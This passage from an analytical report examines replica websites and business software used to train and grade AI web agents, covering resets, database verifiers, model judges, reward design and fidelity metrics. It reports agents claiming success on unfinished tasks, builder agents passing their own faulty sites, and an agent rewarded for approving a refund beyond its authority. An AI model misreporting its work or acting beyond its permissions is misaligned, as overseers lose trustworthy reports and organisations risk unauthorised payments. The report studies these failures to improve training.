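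Recording scales well. Weblica-Cache contains about 15,600 environments and tasks, far more than the number of sites in any of the rebuilt collections. Kar and colleagues keep a recording only if an agent can complete the task with the internet disconnected, which removes recordings that break on playback. The filter probably also biases the collection towards tasks the agent could already do and the routes it happened to take.

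### What a copy costs

The published figures for rebuilding a site measure different things:

| Project | Reported cost or time per site | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | $3.60 and 83.5 minutes on average | Building, debugging and writing about 50 tasks |
| *WebHarbor* | 2 to 6 hours | Human review |
| Xie and colleagues | $2.63 on average, with a median of $1.60 | Model calls with a known price, for 84 sites |

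The average of $2.63 per site is a lower bound because it omits some calls to GPT-6 Astra for seven of the sites and the cost of running browsers and other computing. It comes from 84 of the 244 sites, and Xie and colleagues do not extend it to the others. The separate verifier accounted for about $78 of the $221 they recorded in total, so checking a copy cost roughly half as much as building it.

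The cost is low partly because the models repeatedly reread the same material, and AI companies charge much less for cached text. Each site required an average of about 133 million input tokens (the fragments into which models divide text), about 95% of which were cached.

These amounts are tiny next to the $20,000 price that Kourabi and Patel gave for one commercial website replica. They aren't directly comparable, because a seller's price has to cover wages, failed attempts and a profit, while the research figures leave out the salaries of the people who developed the system. If WebHarbor had paid its reviewers $50 an hour, their time would have cost $100 to $300 a site, many times the recorded cost of the models. The price is therefore unlikely to fall to a few dollars for buyers who want every replica checked by hand.

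### What a partial copy leaves hollow

*WebHarbor* starts from a set of tasks and builds what they require, since no builder could reproduce all of a site like Amazon, with its enormous catalogue and constantly changing offers. Its average site has about 37 types of page and 1,320 images. When somebody adds a task that the copy cannot support, the coding agent builds the missing part, so nobody has to plan the whole site in advance.

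The copy is less complete in the parts that the tasks don't use. The team replaced or approximated features that depend heavily on code in the browser, such as interactive maps and continuously updated prices. Under the instructions, a search needed for a task should return at least six results, but other searches may find very little. An agent that misreads an instruction may therefore reach a dead end after two clicks, which gives it a clue to its mistake that it would not get on the real site, where it could wander through thousands of plausible products.

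Xie and colleagues work in the opposite order for the sites they report. Their system starts at the homepage and explores as many kinds of page as it can reach. A model then writes tasks for the functions that the copy supports. This avoids tailoring the site to a short list of tasks, but it limits the tasks to what the system managed to copy. For example, their version of the Cambridge Dictionary shows no notice when a visitor looks up a word that doesn't exist. People often misspell words when they use a dictionary, but a model that writes tasks from the copy's working functions is unlikely to include a misspelling.

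## How a replica is reset and how an attempt is graded

An agent can click through a booking on a working replica, but training also requires every attempt to start from the same records and end with a reliable grade. The developer can ensure both because they control the database.

### Starting every attempt from the same records

A replica's date is easy to overlook. If a task asks for a flight "next Friday" and the replica uses the real calendar, the right answer changes every week, and after a few months the seed data may contain no flights for that date. Garg and colleagues lock the clock on all their sites for this reason. The *WebHarbor* team tells its coding agents to set a fixed reference date for any task that depends on the date.

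The rest of the starting state comes from a snapshot, a copy of the database that the builder saves before any agent uses the site. In WebHarbor, each attempt runs in its own container, an isolated package that holds one website and everything it needs to run. When the container starts, it copies the snapshot into a fresh database. The agent's bookings and messages go into that copy, and a reset replaces that copy with the original snapshot.

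The WebHarbor instructions require the restored database to match the snapshot byte for byte. SQLite, the database program, can alter its own bookkeeping in the file even when a website saves nothing new, so a site that reloads its seed data at every start could fail the comparison even if every flight and fare is correct. If the data is already there, the loading code must therefore stop before it writes anything. The coding agent also tests an ordinary restart, which must keep a new booking, whereas a reset must remove it.

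Garg and colleagues' sites keep all state in the browser, so there is less to restore. Opening a special page on a site clears that state.

A WebHarbor reset takes 6.68 seconds on average, including the time to move data between machines, and nine out of ten finish within 9 seconds. The team trained its model for 100 rounds and kept 48 groups of five attempts from each round, or 24,000 attempts in total. Running one reset per attempt in sequence would take about 45 hours. Developers avoid this wait by running many copies at once, as Microsoft does with its Echoverse applications. Each copy has its own database, so one agent cannot take the seat that another was about to book.

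### Grading from the stored records

For tasks that change a site's state, Garg and colleagues save the state at the start and at the end. A program then checks the difference between the two against a list of expected values and gives a reward of 1 only if every value matches exactly. A booking with the right flight but the wrong date gets 0, as does making no booking.

Answering a question such as "what time does the earliest flight leave?" changes nothing in the records, so a language model compares the agent's answer with a rubric, a written list of what a correct answer must contain. Some tasks require both an action and an answer, and the agent has to get both right. A few tasks are deliberately impossible, such as booking a flight that does not exist, to test whether the agent recognises and reports this.

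When Microsoft's system creates a task, it queries the database for the correct value or the expected change and stores the result as the task's answer key. The verifier checks the key again after the agent has finished. It accepts an answer that means the same as the stored value, such as $288 for $287.62. When the task requires a change, the verifier compares the database before and after, so an agent that claims to have closed a support ticket fails unless the ticket's record shows it as closed. A task that requires both an answer and a change receives the lower of the two scores.

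Microsoft describes these keys as true by construction. They avoid typing errors and invented facts, but a key can still be wrong if its query doesn't match the instruction. For example, if the instruction is to find the cheapest morning flight and the query leaves out "morning", the key will be a real flight at a real price, but the flight may not be in the morning.

WebHarbor's human reviewers write a separate grading script for each task. A script can check the agent's answer and which pages it visited, as well as the expected change to the database. It rejects attempts that change unrelated records or, if the task only asks for information, make any change to the database. The container keeps the starting snapshot and the log of visited pages under an administrator account, where the agent cannot edit them.

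### One booking from start to verdict

The records in this example are invented. Alice wants the cheapest morning flight from San Francisco to Chicago on 12 December, with an aisle seat. The replica starts with three flights that day:

| Flight | Departs | Fare | Free seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 07:10 | $214 | 9A (window), 9C (aisle) |
| 102 | 09:30 | $189 | 14C and 14D (both aisle), 15A (window) |
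| 103 | 12:20 | $164 | 20C (aisle) |

Alice has two past bookings. A correct attempt adds one booking in her name for flight 102, marks one of the flight's aisle seats as taken, and changes nothing else.

Suppose the agent sorts the flights by price, takes the top result and chooses seat 20C. The site shows a confirmation page. The verifier finds that Alice now has three bookings, and that the new one has the right passenger, date, route and type of seat. But the booking is for flight 103, which leaves after noon, so one check fails and the reward is 0.

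Other attempts at the same task could end like this:

| What the agent did | Change in the records | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Booked flight 102, seat 14C | One new booking, as expected | Pass |
| Booked flight 102, seat 14D | One new booking in the other aisle seat | Pass if the check accepts any aisle seat, fail if it names 14C |
| Filled in every form, never confirmed, and reported success | None | Fail |
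| Booked flight 102, seat 14C, and changed Alice's phone number | The expected booking and an altered profile | Fail under WebHarbor's rules, pass if the checks cover only the booking |

An agent can easily mistake an unfinished task for a finished one. Garg and colleagues describe an agent that had to buy two items on their copy of Amazon. It failed to add the second to the basket and checked out anyway. The agent's own account of the attempt would have been wrong, but the stored order correctly recorded only the first item.

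Two of the verdicts in the table depend on how the check was written. The WebHarbor team acknowledges that its scripts may miss valid alternative solutions, such as seat 14D here. None of these checks evaluates how the agent behaved along the way, such as whether it should have consulted Alice before paying.

### When a model is the judge

Some results are hard to check with a script. In one WebHarbor task, the agent must leave a cleaning company a five-star review that describes the cleaners as thorough and includes the word "spotless". A script can check the star rating and find the word, but deciding whether the review describes the cleaners as thorough takes some understanding of language, so WebHarbor also uses a model as a judge.

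This judge receives the instruction, the reviewer's rubric, the agent's answer, its full trajectory and the screenshots. It can also inspect the database before and after the attempt, the website's code, and the script and its verdict. It decides whether the agent succeeded, the agent failed, or a defect in the website made the task impossible. It cannot change the script's verdict.

The judge that supplied the training reward, GPT-4.1, had much less information. It saw only the final answer, the list of actions and three recent screenshots. The scripts also ran during training, but the team only logged their results. It wanted to use the same reward as OpenWebRL, the agent trained on live sites, so that any difference between the two agents would come from the websites. That makes sense for the comparison, but it means the project's own training run did not use a replica's most distinctive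 advantage, a reward read from the database.

Microsoft objects that rewards of this kind are as noisy as the judge, and that an agent learns the judge's blind spots instead of the task. Yet its own RL run relied partly on screenshots. The reward for each attempt was the database verifier's score plus a score that GPT-4.1 gave each step based on screenshots. The verifier also uses GPT-4.1 as a judge. On 25 held-out tasks in each of five applications, the agent's score rose from 58% to 69%. Those scores also came from a model judge, so they are not an independent check on the reward.

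In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of scoring the progress of partly trained agents: by visible activity such as clicks and edited forms, by a model's reading of the page, and by conditions in the database. The database score best predicted whether the agent had completed the task. The model gave too much credit when the page looked right but a hidden field was wrong. Zhang and colleagues designed the database score themselves, and they also used the database to define success, which favours a score that reads the same records. Still, the model's mistake is what one would expect from a grader that can't see what the site has stored.

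### What training does with a wrong verdict

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on how training uses it. WebHarbor used a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which calculates each attempt's advantage from the mean and standard deviation of its group's rewards, as in the first flight-booking example. If a share p of the group succeeds, each success gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)), so training reinforces a success more strongly when fewer attempts in the group succeed.

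The table applies this to eight attempts at Alice's booking.

| What happens | Passes | Effect on the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct bookings, and the verifier grades all eight correctly | 2 | Correct +1.73, wrong −0.58 |
| The "confirm" button is broken | 0 | None |
| Two correct bookings, and the verifier also passes an afternoon flight | 3 | Correct +1.29, afternoon flight +1.29, others −0.77 |
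| Two correct bookings, and the verifier rejects one of them | 1 | Accepted booking +2.65, rejected booking −0.38, others −0.38 |
| No correct booking, and the verifier passes an afternoon flight | 1 | Afternoon flight +2.65, others −0.38 |

A broken button wastes compute but does not mislead the agent, because the agent learns nothing from a group of eight attempts that all receive the same reward. WebHarbor discards such groups.

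A verifier that passes an attempt with the wrong flight does more damage, because training then makes the agent more likely to book an afternoon flight when someone asks for a morning one. The effect is largest on tasks the agent cannot yet do. If none of the eight attempts books the right flight but the verifier passes one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, more than a real success gets when two of the eight succeed.

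Intermittent faults are also harmful. If the button works for row 20 but not for row 14, the attempts that chose row 20 succeed, and the agent learns a preference for row 20 that nothing on the airline's real site would justify.

### Telling a weak agent from a broken website

An agent can score zero because it made a mistake, a button did not work, the task was impossible or the verifier checked the wrong thing. Microsoft therefore looks for the cause of a failure before using it to train the agent. Its system assigns each fault to the database, the server program, the visible pages, the wording of the task or the verifier. A repair program for that part makes a change and tests it on the running application, and the system undoes the change if it makes things worse.

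The repairs in Echoverse show how much a fault can distort a score:

- In EchoForum, a discussion site, one set of 37 tasks had no successes at all. After Microsoft fixed the pages and made them load faster, 36 of the 37 were solved.
- In EchoChat, a messaging application, the verifier no longer matched the data. Realigning it raised the share of tasks that could be graded from 34% to 99%.
- In EchoStay, which handles holiday rentals, a faulty control for the number of guests prevented correct bookings from registering. The repair raised the share of those bookings that could be completed from 48% to 78%.
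- EchoForge, the code-hosting site, had a function on its server but no button to reach it.

None of these changes made an agent more capable. The EchoForum figure covers only a set of tasks that were already failing, so it does not measure improvement across the whole site. The EchoChat figure counts tasks the verifier could grade, and an agent may still fail many of them.

Microsoft reports that an agent learned more after repairs to the EchoStay website. Over two rounds of work on the site, the score of the model trained there rose from 16.2% to 38.5%, while the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 50.4%. The training examples changed along with the website, so the effect of the repairs can't be separated from the effect of the new examples. If the model was also tested on the repaired site, some of the increase may come from tasks that had been impossible before the repairs.

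### How much the checks contribute to learning

Zhang and colleagues separated some of these effects by removing one part of their system at a time. They generated 500 websites for shopping, banking, healthcare and three other areas. The sites have the same kinds of faults as a badly made replica, although they do not copy particular services. Before any repair, each site had 12.4 defects on average, and only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible, meaning that a search could find a sequence of actions that completed them.

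Simple automatic checks for problems such as dead links and invalid database fields raised that share to only 53.2%. The full system also uses language models to check for implausible content, contradictions between pages and missing steps, and it repairs the problems they find. This raised the share to 94.8% and took an average of 18 minutes per site. Because the system searches for workable sequences when it makes repairs, human testers' success is a useful second measure. They completed 36.9% of the tasks on the unrepaired sites and 91.4% on the repaired ones.

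The researchers then trained a small agent on the sites and tested it on others that they had held out:

| Version of the system | Feasible tasks | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94.8% | 58.7% |
| Without the check that tasks are feasible | 75.6% | 38.5% |
| Without rewards for partial progress | 94.8% | 42.6% |
| Without validation of database changes | 93.9% | 48.1% |
| Without the check for contradictions between pages | 84.3% | 48.8% |

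Removing the feasibility check lowered the agent's score by about 20 percentage points. In the GRPO example, the agent learns nothing from an impossible task, but in this setup such a task can make the agent worse. Zhang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with a learned estimate of future reward in place of the group average, and gave the agent a small penalty for every step. An agent that does everything right on a broken site therefore still receives a negative reward, and training can push it away from good actions.

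In a further test, the researchers put individual defects back into repaired sites. Odd content, such as placeholder text, had been common in the original sites but often did little harm. Missing submit buttons and forms the agent could not open were rarer and caused the largest losses. A builder with limited time should therefore make sure the agent can finish a booking before fixing strange hotel descriptions.

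The rewards for partial progress mattered almost as much as the feasibility check. At each step k the agent receives

r_k = C_k + α(Ψ_{k+1} − Ψ_k) − γε_k − η

C_k is 1 if the task is now complete and 0 otherwise. Ψ is the weighted share of the task's intermediate conditions that the site's state meets, so the bracketed term measures progress during the step. ε_k is 1 if the simulator rejects an invalid change to the database, and η is the penalty for each step. The researchers set α to 0.5, γ to 0.2 and η to 0.01.

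Suppose a booking has four equally important conditions: the right flight, an aisle seat, the passenger's details and payment. Choosing the right flight raises Ψ from 0 to 0.25, which earns 0.125 minus the step cost of 0.01. If the agent cancels the choice, it loses the 0.125, so it gains nothing by repeatedly choosing and cancelling the flight. An agent that never completes a booking can still learn that choosing the right flight was progress.

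The results come from three training runs for each version, with an agent of fewer than 10 million parameters that reads a page's code instead of screenshots. They are good evidence that broken tasks can spoil training, but the size of the effect could be quite different for a large model that already knows how websites work.

### Where WebHarbor's graders disagree

WebHarbor's test set has 306 tasks, and the team graded the attempts with both the scripts and the model judge that was given more information. The team ran four of the eight models in both a browser-control program and OpenCode, a general coding agent that it fitted with browser tools. The other four, all small web agents, used only the browser-control program. The table gives some of the results.

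| Model and setup | Passed by script | Passed by judge | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, browser control | 86.7% | 95.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 83.0% | 95.7% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenCode | 79.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4.1, browser control | 26.4% | 37.9% | 93.5% |
| OpenWebRL-4B-SFT, browser control | 29.1% | 35.5% | 90.6% |
| WebHarbor-4B, browser control | 30.0% | 41.5% | 87.0% |

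The team writes that GPT-6 Astra exceeds 95% under both measures and concludes that the test is saturated for the strongest models. Its results support this only for the judge's grades, since Astra failed between 13% and 17% of the tasks when graded by the scripts. Some of those failures may be correct attempts that an overly strict script rejected, but the scores alone are not enough to tell.

The judge passed more attempts than the scripts did in every row. For WebHarbor-4B, the model the team trained on its replicas, the two graders disagreed on 13% of attempts, and their pass rates differed by 11.5 percentage points. If these figures cover the same attempts, then in nearly every disagreement the judge passed the attempt and the script failed it.

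However, the graders' rates do not always cover the same attempts. For GPT-4.1, the graders agreed 93.5% of the time, so their rates would differ by at most 6.5 points if they covered the same attempts, but they differ by 11.5. The agreement figure counts only attempts with both verdicts, so missing verdicts probably explain part of the discrepancy.

The team selected the test tasks partly for the high agreement that it presents as a sign of the test set's reliability. It ran five models on the candidate tasks and kept those where the scripts and a judging agent powered by GPT-5.6 Sol mostly reached the same verdict. The judge may also see the script's verdict before giving its own. Both choices tend to raise agreement, and tasks outside the test set may be harder to grade consistently.

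The disagreement affects how much WebHarbor-4B seems to have learned from RL. Its starting point was OpenWebRL-4B-SFT, a model trained only by imitation. RL improved its score by 6 points (about 18 of 306 tasks) when the judge graded the attempts, but by 0.9 points (about three tasks) when the scripts did, and the smaller gain could easily be chance.

Since a model judge also supplied the training reward, the agent may have learned to produce attempts that look convincing. But the test judge could inspect the database, and the scores it gave still improved, which is some evidence against that explanation. The scripts may instead have rejected valid solutions that the agent had learned. People would have to review the disputed attempts to find out which grader was right.

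## How closely replicas match the originals

A replica can reset perfectly and grade every booking correctly and still be a poor copy of the airline's site. Fidelity has at least four parts, and a copy can do well on one and badly on another:

- Appearance is the layout, colours, typefaces and images on the screen.
- Content is the information on the page, such as flights, fares, reviews and product photographs.
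- Behaviour is how the site responds to an action, for example whether "sort by price" reorders the flights.
- Ranking is whether the agents that do better on the live site also do better on the copy.

A replica can look like the original shop without reproducing its content. The *CUA-GYM* copy of Amazon has the structure of the real storefront, but *WebHarbor* points out that generic scenery replaces the product photographs. An agent can practise finding the search box there but can't learn to choose a lamp by its looks. In the WebAnything copy of Best Buy, Xie and colleagues found 184 computer-generated drawings and a homepage of invented products and stores.

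The WebHarbor team counted 56 image files in the whole CUA-GYM collection and 201,946 in its own. The team chose this measure, which counts only images stored with a site and misses any that a page loads from the internet.

### Scoring looks and text

Pixel similarity compares two screenshots point by point. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. Xie and colleagues define the score as

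1 − MAE / 255

where MAE is the mean absolute difference between the two screenshots' values. Identical screenshots score 1. Two pages with completely different text can also score well if most of both pages is white.

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Zhou Wang and colleagues published in 2004, compares small patches of the screenshots, for example 7 by 7 pixels. For a patch x of the original and the matching patch y of the copy,

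SSIM(x, y) = [(2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

Here μ is a patch's average brightness and σ² is its variance, which is large if the patch has strong contrasts. The covariance σ_xy is high if light and dark areas fall in the same places in both patches. C₁ and C₂ are constants, usually about 6.5 and 58.5, that keep the result stable when a patch is nearly black or nearly uniform. The page's score is the average over all patches. Identical pages score 1, and unrelated patterns score around 0.

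Suppose half the pixels in the original patch have brightness 240 and half 160.

| The same patch in the copy | Pixel similarity | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern, 20 levels darker | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Plain grey at 200 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Light and dark swapped, as when thin stripes move by one pixel | 0.69 | −0.96 |

If a replica is missing a pattern, such as a button label, its structural similarity (SSIM) score falls while its pixel similarity hardly changes. But SSIM also falls sharply when elements shift slightly, even if the shift would make no difference to an agent. For example, a slightly taller banner can lower the score of everything beneath it.

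Neither measure reflects what a picture means. WebHarbor's version of an arXiv abstract page appears to have been a "not found" error, yet its SSIM was 0.655, higher than the 0.631 for WebAnything's version. The empty areas of the error page probably matched the white space on the original.

Text F1 compares words instead. A program lists the words and punctuation marks on both pages and counts how many they share. Precision P is the share of the copy's words that also appear in the original, recall R is the share of the original's words that appear in the copy, and

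F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the original has 100 words, the copy has 80, and they share 60, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67.

This score does not account for photographs or for where words appear on the page. A copy of the airline's site that swapped the fares of the morning and afternoon flights would still score 1, even though an agent looking for the cheaper flight would book the wrong one.

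Researchers who train models to write web pages have tried measures that depend less on exact positions. *InterWebCoder* (2026) describes IWR-Bench, a benchmark that compares the text in screenshots of the original and generated pages, compares visual features extracted by an image model, and uses Gemini to judge the overall resemblance. A model used as a judge can ignore harmless shifts in position, but it can also miss errors such as a wrong price.

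### WebAnything against WebHarbor

Xie and colleagues compared their automatically built copies of five sites with WebHarbor's copies of the same sites: Apple, arXiv, Cambridge Dictionary, ESPN and Hugging Face's page of research papers. They used 14 saved page states as references. They also ran 30 planned tests of functions such as searching, submitting forms and saving changes, with the internet disconnected.

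| Measure | WebAnything | WebHarbor |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| SSIM | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Text F1 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Pages that people judged closer to the original overall | 12 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Pages that people judged severely different from the original | 0 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| Function tests passed | 19 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The human judgements came from a blind audit in which three people saw the original page next to the two copies, in random order and without names or scores, and discussed each page until they agreed. They called the other two pages ties. They judged that WebAnything's copy better preserved the information an agent would need on ten pages, tied on three and was worse on one, from ESPN.

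WebHarbor did better than WebAnything on the function tests. It passed all 23 tests that could run, while WebAnything passed 19 of 20. WebHarbor's other seven tests were blocked or needed something the copies did not support. WebHarbor still had faults not reflected in this score. For example, its copy of Apple's site kept the shopping bag after a restart but lost the customer's login.

WebAnything's developers ran the comparison themselves, on only five sites. The result on appearance favours them, so it needs independent confirmation. The result on functions goes against their interest, which makes it more believable, but a difference of four tests could easily be chance.

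Two of the five original sites used as references, Apple and ESPN, had not displayed properly when the researchers saved them. On Apple's page, the file that sets the typefaces had failed to load, so a copy with the correct typeface could lose points. Excluding these two sites narrows the gap in SSIM, with WebAnything at 0.81 and WebHarbor at 0.69.

The Text F1 gap is the least trustworthy. Xie and colleagues extracted the originals' text with JavaScript switched off and the copies' text with it switched on. If a site uses JavaScript to load its headlines, they are missing from the reference text, and a copy that shows them loses precision. Timing also matters, because ESPN's headlines change all day and an accurate copy made on a different day from the reference would share few of them.

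A live site may look different to different people, even on the same day. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 17 simulated phone apps for *AppSim-Bench* partly because the real ones vary so much. In their examples, the same task produces different search suggestions in different environments, and a shopping cart is available in one environment but not in another.

Xie and colleagues tried to compare copies with current live pages, but could use only three of the 12 pages they had planned. For eight pages, the live site blocked access or showed a login or public landing page instead, and for another, the rival copy failed. One of the remaining three was the weather site's homepage, where the live version showed Hong Kong and WebAnything's copy showed New York. That copy's SSIM was 0.44, partly because of the different location and partly because the content had changed since the copy was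 made.

The other two pages came from Coursera, which sells online courses. The copy by Chae and colleagues had the homepage of a different product, Coursera for Campus. Even so, it had a higher average SSIM over the two pages than WebAnything's copy (0.53 against 0.47), but a lower text F1 (0.19 against 0.42).

### Better looks with fewer working functions

The split between appearance and function fits how the two projects work, since WebHarbor's reviewers try out every task while WebAnything starts from detailed recordings of pages.

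A developer choosing between WebHarbor and WebAnything would need to decide how much function and appearance each matter. IWR-Bench weights function at 70% and appearance at 30%. Applying those weights to the share of function tests passed and to SSIM gives WebHarbor 0.72 and WebAnything 0.68. With equal weights, WebAnything leads by 0.71 to 0.70. Xie and colleagues sensibly do not combine their measures into one score, since the winner would depend on weights that nobody has justified for training agents.

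Screenshots are a poor way to inspect a replica before buying or using it, because a dead button looks the same as a working one. Missing parts of the interface can also keep a replica from behaving correctly. *Mage-VL-Cowork* notes that early mock sites simplified their pages so much that they dropped controls an agent needs for longer tasks.

Function scores can also give too favourable an impression. Chae and colleagues had four graduate students examine samples of their 149 recreated sites. The students rated the sites' looks 4.7 out of 5 and found that functions worked 90% of the time on average:

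| Function | Worked |
|---|---|
| Navigation | 100% |
| Forms | 100% |
| Login | 95% |
| Signing up | 94% |
| Filters | 88% |
| Search | 81% |

A task often needs several of these at once. If faults occur independently, login, search and filtering will all work only about 68% of the time (0.95 × 0.81 × 0.88) for an agent that needs all three. *LongWebBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated web pages, shows this effect by reporting the share of steps that work, the share of whole tasks that can be completed, and the share of pages on which every task can be completed.

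Xie and colleagues got a lower figure when they tested five of Chae and colleagues' sites. Those sites passed 21 of 33 tests (64%), while the WebAnything collection's copies of the same sites passed 29. Of the 12 tests that Chae and colleagues' sites did not pass, five could not run. The New York page on their weather site also failed offline because it depended on an outside data service. Neither team was neutral, and they used different samples and tests, so the true figure for Chae and colleagues' whole collection could be closer to either team's result.

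Most of these tests count every function equally, although people use some pages far more than others. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *PhoneWorld*, weight their measure by use. They recorded people's routes through real phone apps and gave each type of page p a weight:

f(p) = visits to p / visits to all pages

A search page with 20% of the visits then counts for 20% of the score. In an audit of simulated apps, pages that accounted for 97.7% of visits appeared in the copy. Pages with 92.4% of visits could be reached by navigation, but those that worked accounted for only 73.0%. The builders ran this audit too, and it covered four of their 34 apps, but the drop of nearly 20 points between reachable and working pages fits the pattern in the website tests.

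Weighting pages by visits can give too little weight to pages that matter for training. A payment page may account for very few of the visits to a travel site, since people look at many flights before they buy one, but an agent that buys tickets has to use that page every time.

### Faults the builders overlooked

In the *WebHarbor* pilot, 13 of the 26 sites had visual faults and 14 had broken or shallow functions, with at least one site having both. These figures describe the sites before human reviewers had them repaired, so they do not show how common faults are in the finished collection.

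For a larger set of examples from the construction records in *WebAnything*, Xie and colleagues paired 229 reports by builders on their own sites with later reports from the separate verifier. The builder had passed its own site in 219 cases. Of those, the verifier passed 56, failed 139 and could not finish checking 24 because of obstacles at the live site.

Some of the 139 builders' reports may have been correct, since the verifier can also make errors and the builder's and verifier's reports often covered different versions of a site or different sets of checks. The researchers found concrete evidence of a discrepancy in 39 of the 139, spread over 22 sites. Only one of the 39, the comparison of Stashmedia's images, involved exactly the same files and the same kind of check. The evidence shows that self-checks miss real faults, but it is too uneven to establish how often.

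The copy of the website of ACCA, an accountancy body, had such a fault. The builder reported that all 334 controls it checked worked. The verifier tried 336 and found 11 that did not, because a cookie banner covered them and intercepted the clicks. The verifier also failed five of the 12 pages it checked for appearance, while the builder had passed all 11 it checked.

*WebForge* (2026), a benchmark that uses generated websites, deliberately adds cookie notices, pop-ups and network delays because agents meet them on real sites. A cookie banner in a replica is therefore not necessarily a fault, but on the ACCA copy the links under the banner did not lead where they should. A checker has to know how the original behaves to tell a realistic nuisance from a mistake.

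### Whether agents rank the same way on the copy

A replica with different fonts and invented products could still be useful for comparing agents if the best agent on the copy is also the best on the live site. WebHarbor tested this by comparing four agents' scores on the live websites in the WebVoyager benchmark with their scores on its own copies of those sites.

| Agent | Live sites | Replicas | Difference in points |
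|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 66.4% | 76.4% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | 10.2 |

All four agents scored higher on the replicas than on the live sites, but their ranking stayed the same. Four agents can be ranked in 24 ways, so the rankings would match by chance about 4% of the time even if scores on the replicas were unrelated to scores on the live sites. Matching the ranking also doesn't require high fidelity, because a capable agent would probably outscore a weak one even on a fairly crude replica.

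The gaps between agents were much smaller on the copies than on the live sites. Orchard-4B beat GPT-5.1 by 18.2 points on the live sites but by only 3.8 on the copies. The gap between Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B and GPT-5.1 shrank from 10.5 points to 1.7, small enough that another run might reverse their order. A developer could use results from the copies to guess which agent would do better on the live sites, but not by how much.

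The team attributes the higher scores on the replicas to fewer access restrictions and to tasks that have not gone out of date. The replicas may also be easier, with fewer products to search and fewer distractions.

The 52.6% score for Qwen3-VL-4B matches one that *WebHarbor* takes from another team's paper and lists in a table that excludes attempts stopped by CAPTCHAs. If the two scores are the same measurement, blocking cannot explain much of that agent's 10-point improvement. The live and replica scores would also have come from different teams, and perhaps from different versions of the live sites.

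The order does not hold in another set of WebHarbor's results. OpenWebRL-4B, the agent trained by RL on live sites, scored 74.1% on WebVoyager, compared with 60.2% for OpenWebRL-4B-SFT, the model it started from. On WebHarbor's 306-task test set, the starting model did better. The scripts passed 29.1% of its attempts and 19.7% of OpenWebRL-4B's, and the model judge also put the starting model about 10 points ahead.

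WebHarbor's test includes logins and changes to stored records, which WebVoyager mostly avoids, so the reversal does not prove that the websites are poor copies. It does mean that a ranking from the replicas may not hold for a different mix of tasks on live sites. Isolating the effect of the copy would require giving a larger group of agents the same tasks on both versions at about the same time, and leaving out tasks that no longer work on the live site.

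### The missing measurements of commercial replicas

All the figures so far come from research projects. No comparable measurement of a commercial seller's replicas appears to be public, even though labs pay far more for them. Garg and colleagues call AGI's 11 copies "high-fidelity" and describe how they reproduce the originals' main functions, but this description shows what the builders aimed for rather than measuring how closely the copies match. Halluminate's founder dismissed copies that are only 80% right but did not explain how to measure that percentage.

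AGI's sites would be relatively easy for an outsider to test because anyone can open them in a browser without an account. A tester could try a list of ordinary actions from United's website on FlyUnified and record which work and which give a different result. Replicas that sellers keep private are harder to assess. The labs that buy them can run such tests, but they will probably keep the results private, as they do their orders.

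## Copies of business software and desktop systems

An online shop mostly deals with one customer at a time, but in a company's software, one employee's actions change what the others see and what they may do next. Microsoft argues that the difficulty of such systems lies in permissions, shared records and audit histories (logs of who changed what), and that shallow clones skip these. In one of its examples, a cancelled meeting has to disappear from both people's calendars.

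Companies also customise the software they buy. Two firms that use Salesforce may have different fields on their forms and different rules about who can approve a discount. A copy of a Salesforce installation is harder to check for accuracy than a copy of United's public website, because there are a great many different installations and nearly all of them are behind a company login.

### A refund that needs a manager

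At an imaginary company, support staff can refund up to $100 on their own. Dana, a support agent, wants to refund a customer $180, so her manager, Omar, has to approve it.

| What happens | Status of the refund | Money paid | New line in the audit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana requests $180 | Awaiting approval | $0 | Dana requested $180 |
| Dana tries to approve it herself | Awaiting approval | $0 | Refused, over Dana's limit |
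| Omar approves it | Approved | $180 | Omar approved $180 |

The request must also appear in Omar's list of approvals, and the payment in the customer's account. A copy with a perfect refund page can still get these wrong, because they appear on screens that Dana never opens.

Leaving a permission check out of the copy can do more harm than leaving out a page. If the copy lets an employee approve her own refund request and the verifier checks only for a $180 refund, the attempt earns full reward, and RL makes the agent more likely to do it again. On the real system, the agent would then be refused, which it has never practised handling, or, if the permissions were set up carelessly, it would pay out money without authority. The verifier should therefore check that the records show exactly one payment, approved by someone with the right to approve it.

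The correct final state depends on where the task stops. If the agent is doing Dana's job and Omar has not answered, it should leave the request pending and report that. If the task continues past the approval, something has to play Omar. Wang and colleagues confine every change in their mock applications to one session so that parallel attempts don't affect each other, but this also leaves each agent without coworkers. The builder has to supply them as scripts or language models, and a scripted manager who approves every request gives the agent no practice with refusals.

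The $100 limit is a setting too. If it never changes, the agent can memorise the number instead of learning to look it up, and will then make mistakes at a company where the limit is $250. The builder can vary the limit between tasks, as long as every attempt in a group has the same limit.

### Running the real program

A developer who runs the original program does not have to copy its rules. The desktop benchmark OSWorld gives each agent a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, with ordinary programs on it. The developer resets the machine by restoring a saved image of it. Wang and colleagues list GPT-5.5 at 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a variant of the benchmark. Sixteen of their own 110 training environments are desktop programs for tasks such as office work, image editing and software development.

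Software licences affect which programs a developer can use. OSWorld-Verified has spreadsheet tasks in LibreOffice Calc, which is free to install on as many machines as a training run needs. Many offices use Microsoft Excel instead, so the agent practises on a real product but may be deployed on a different one.

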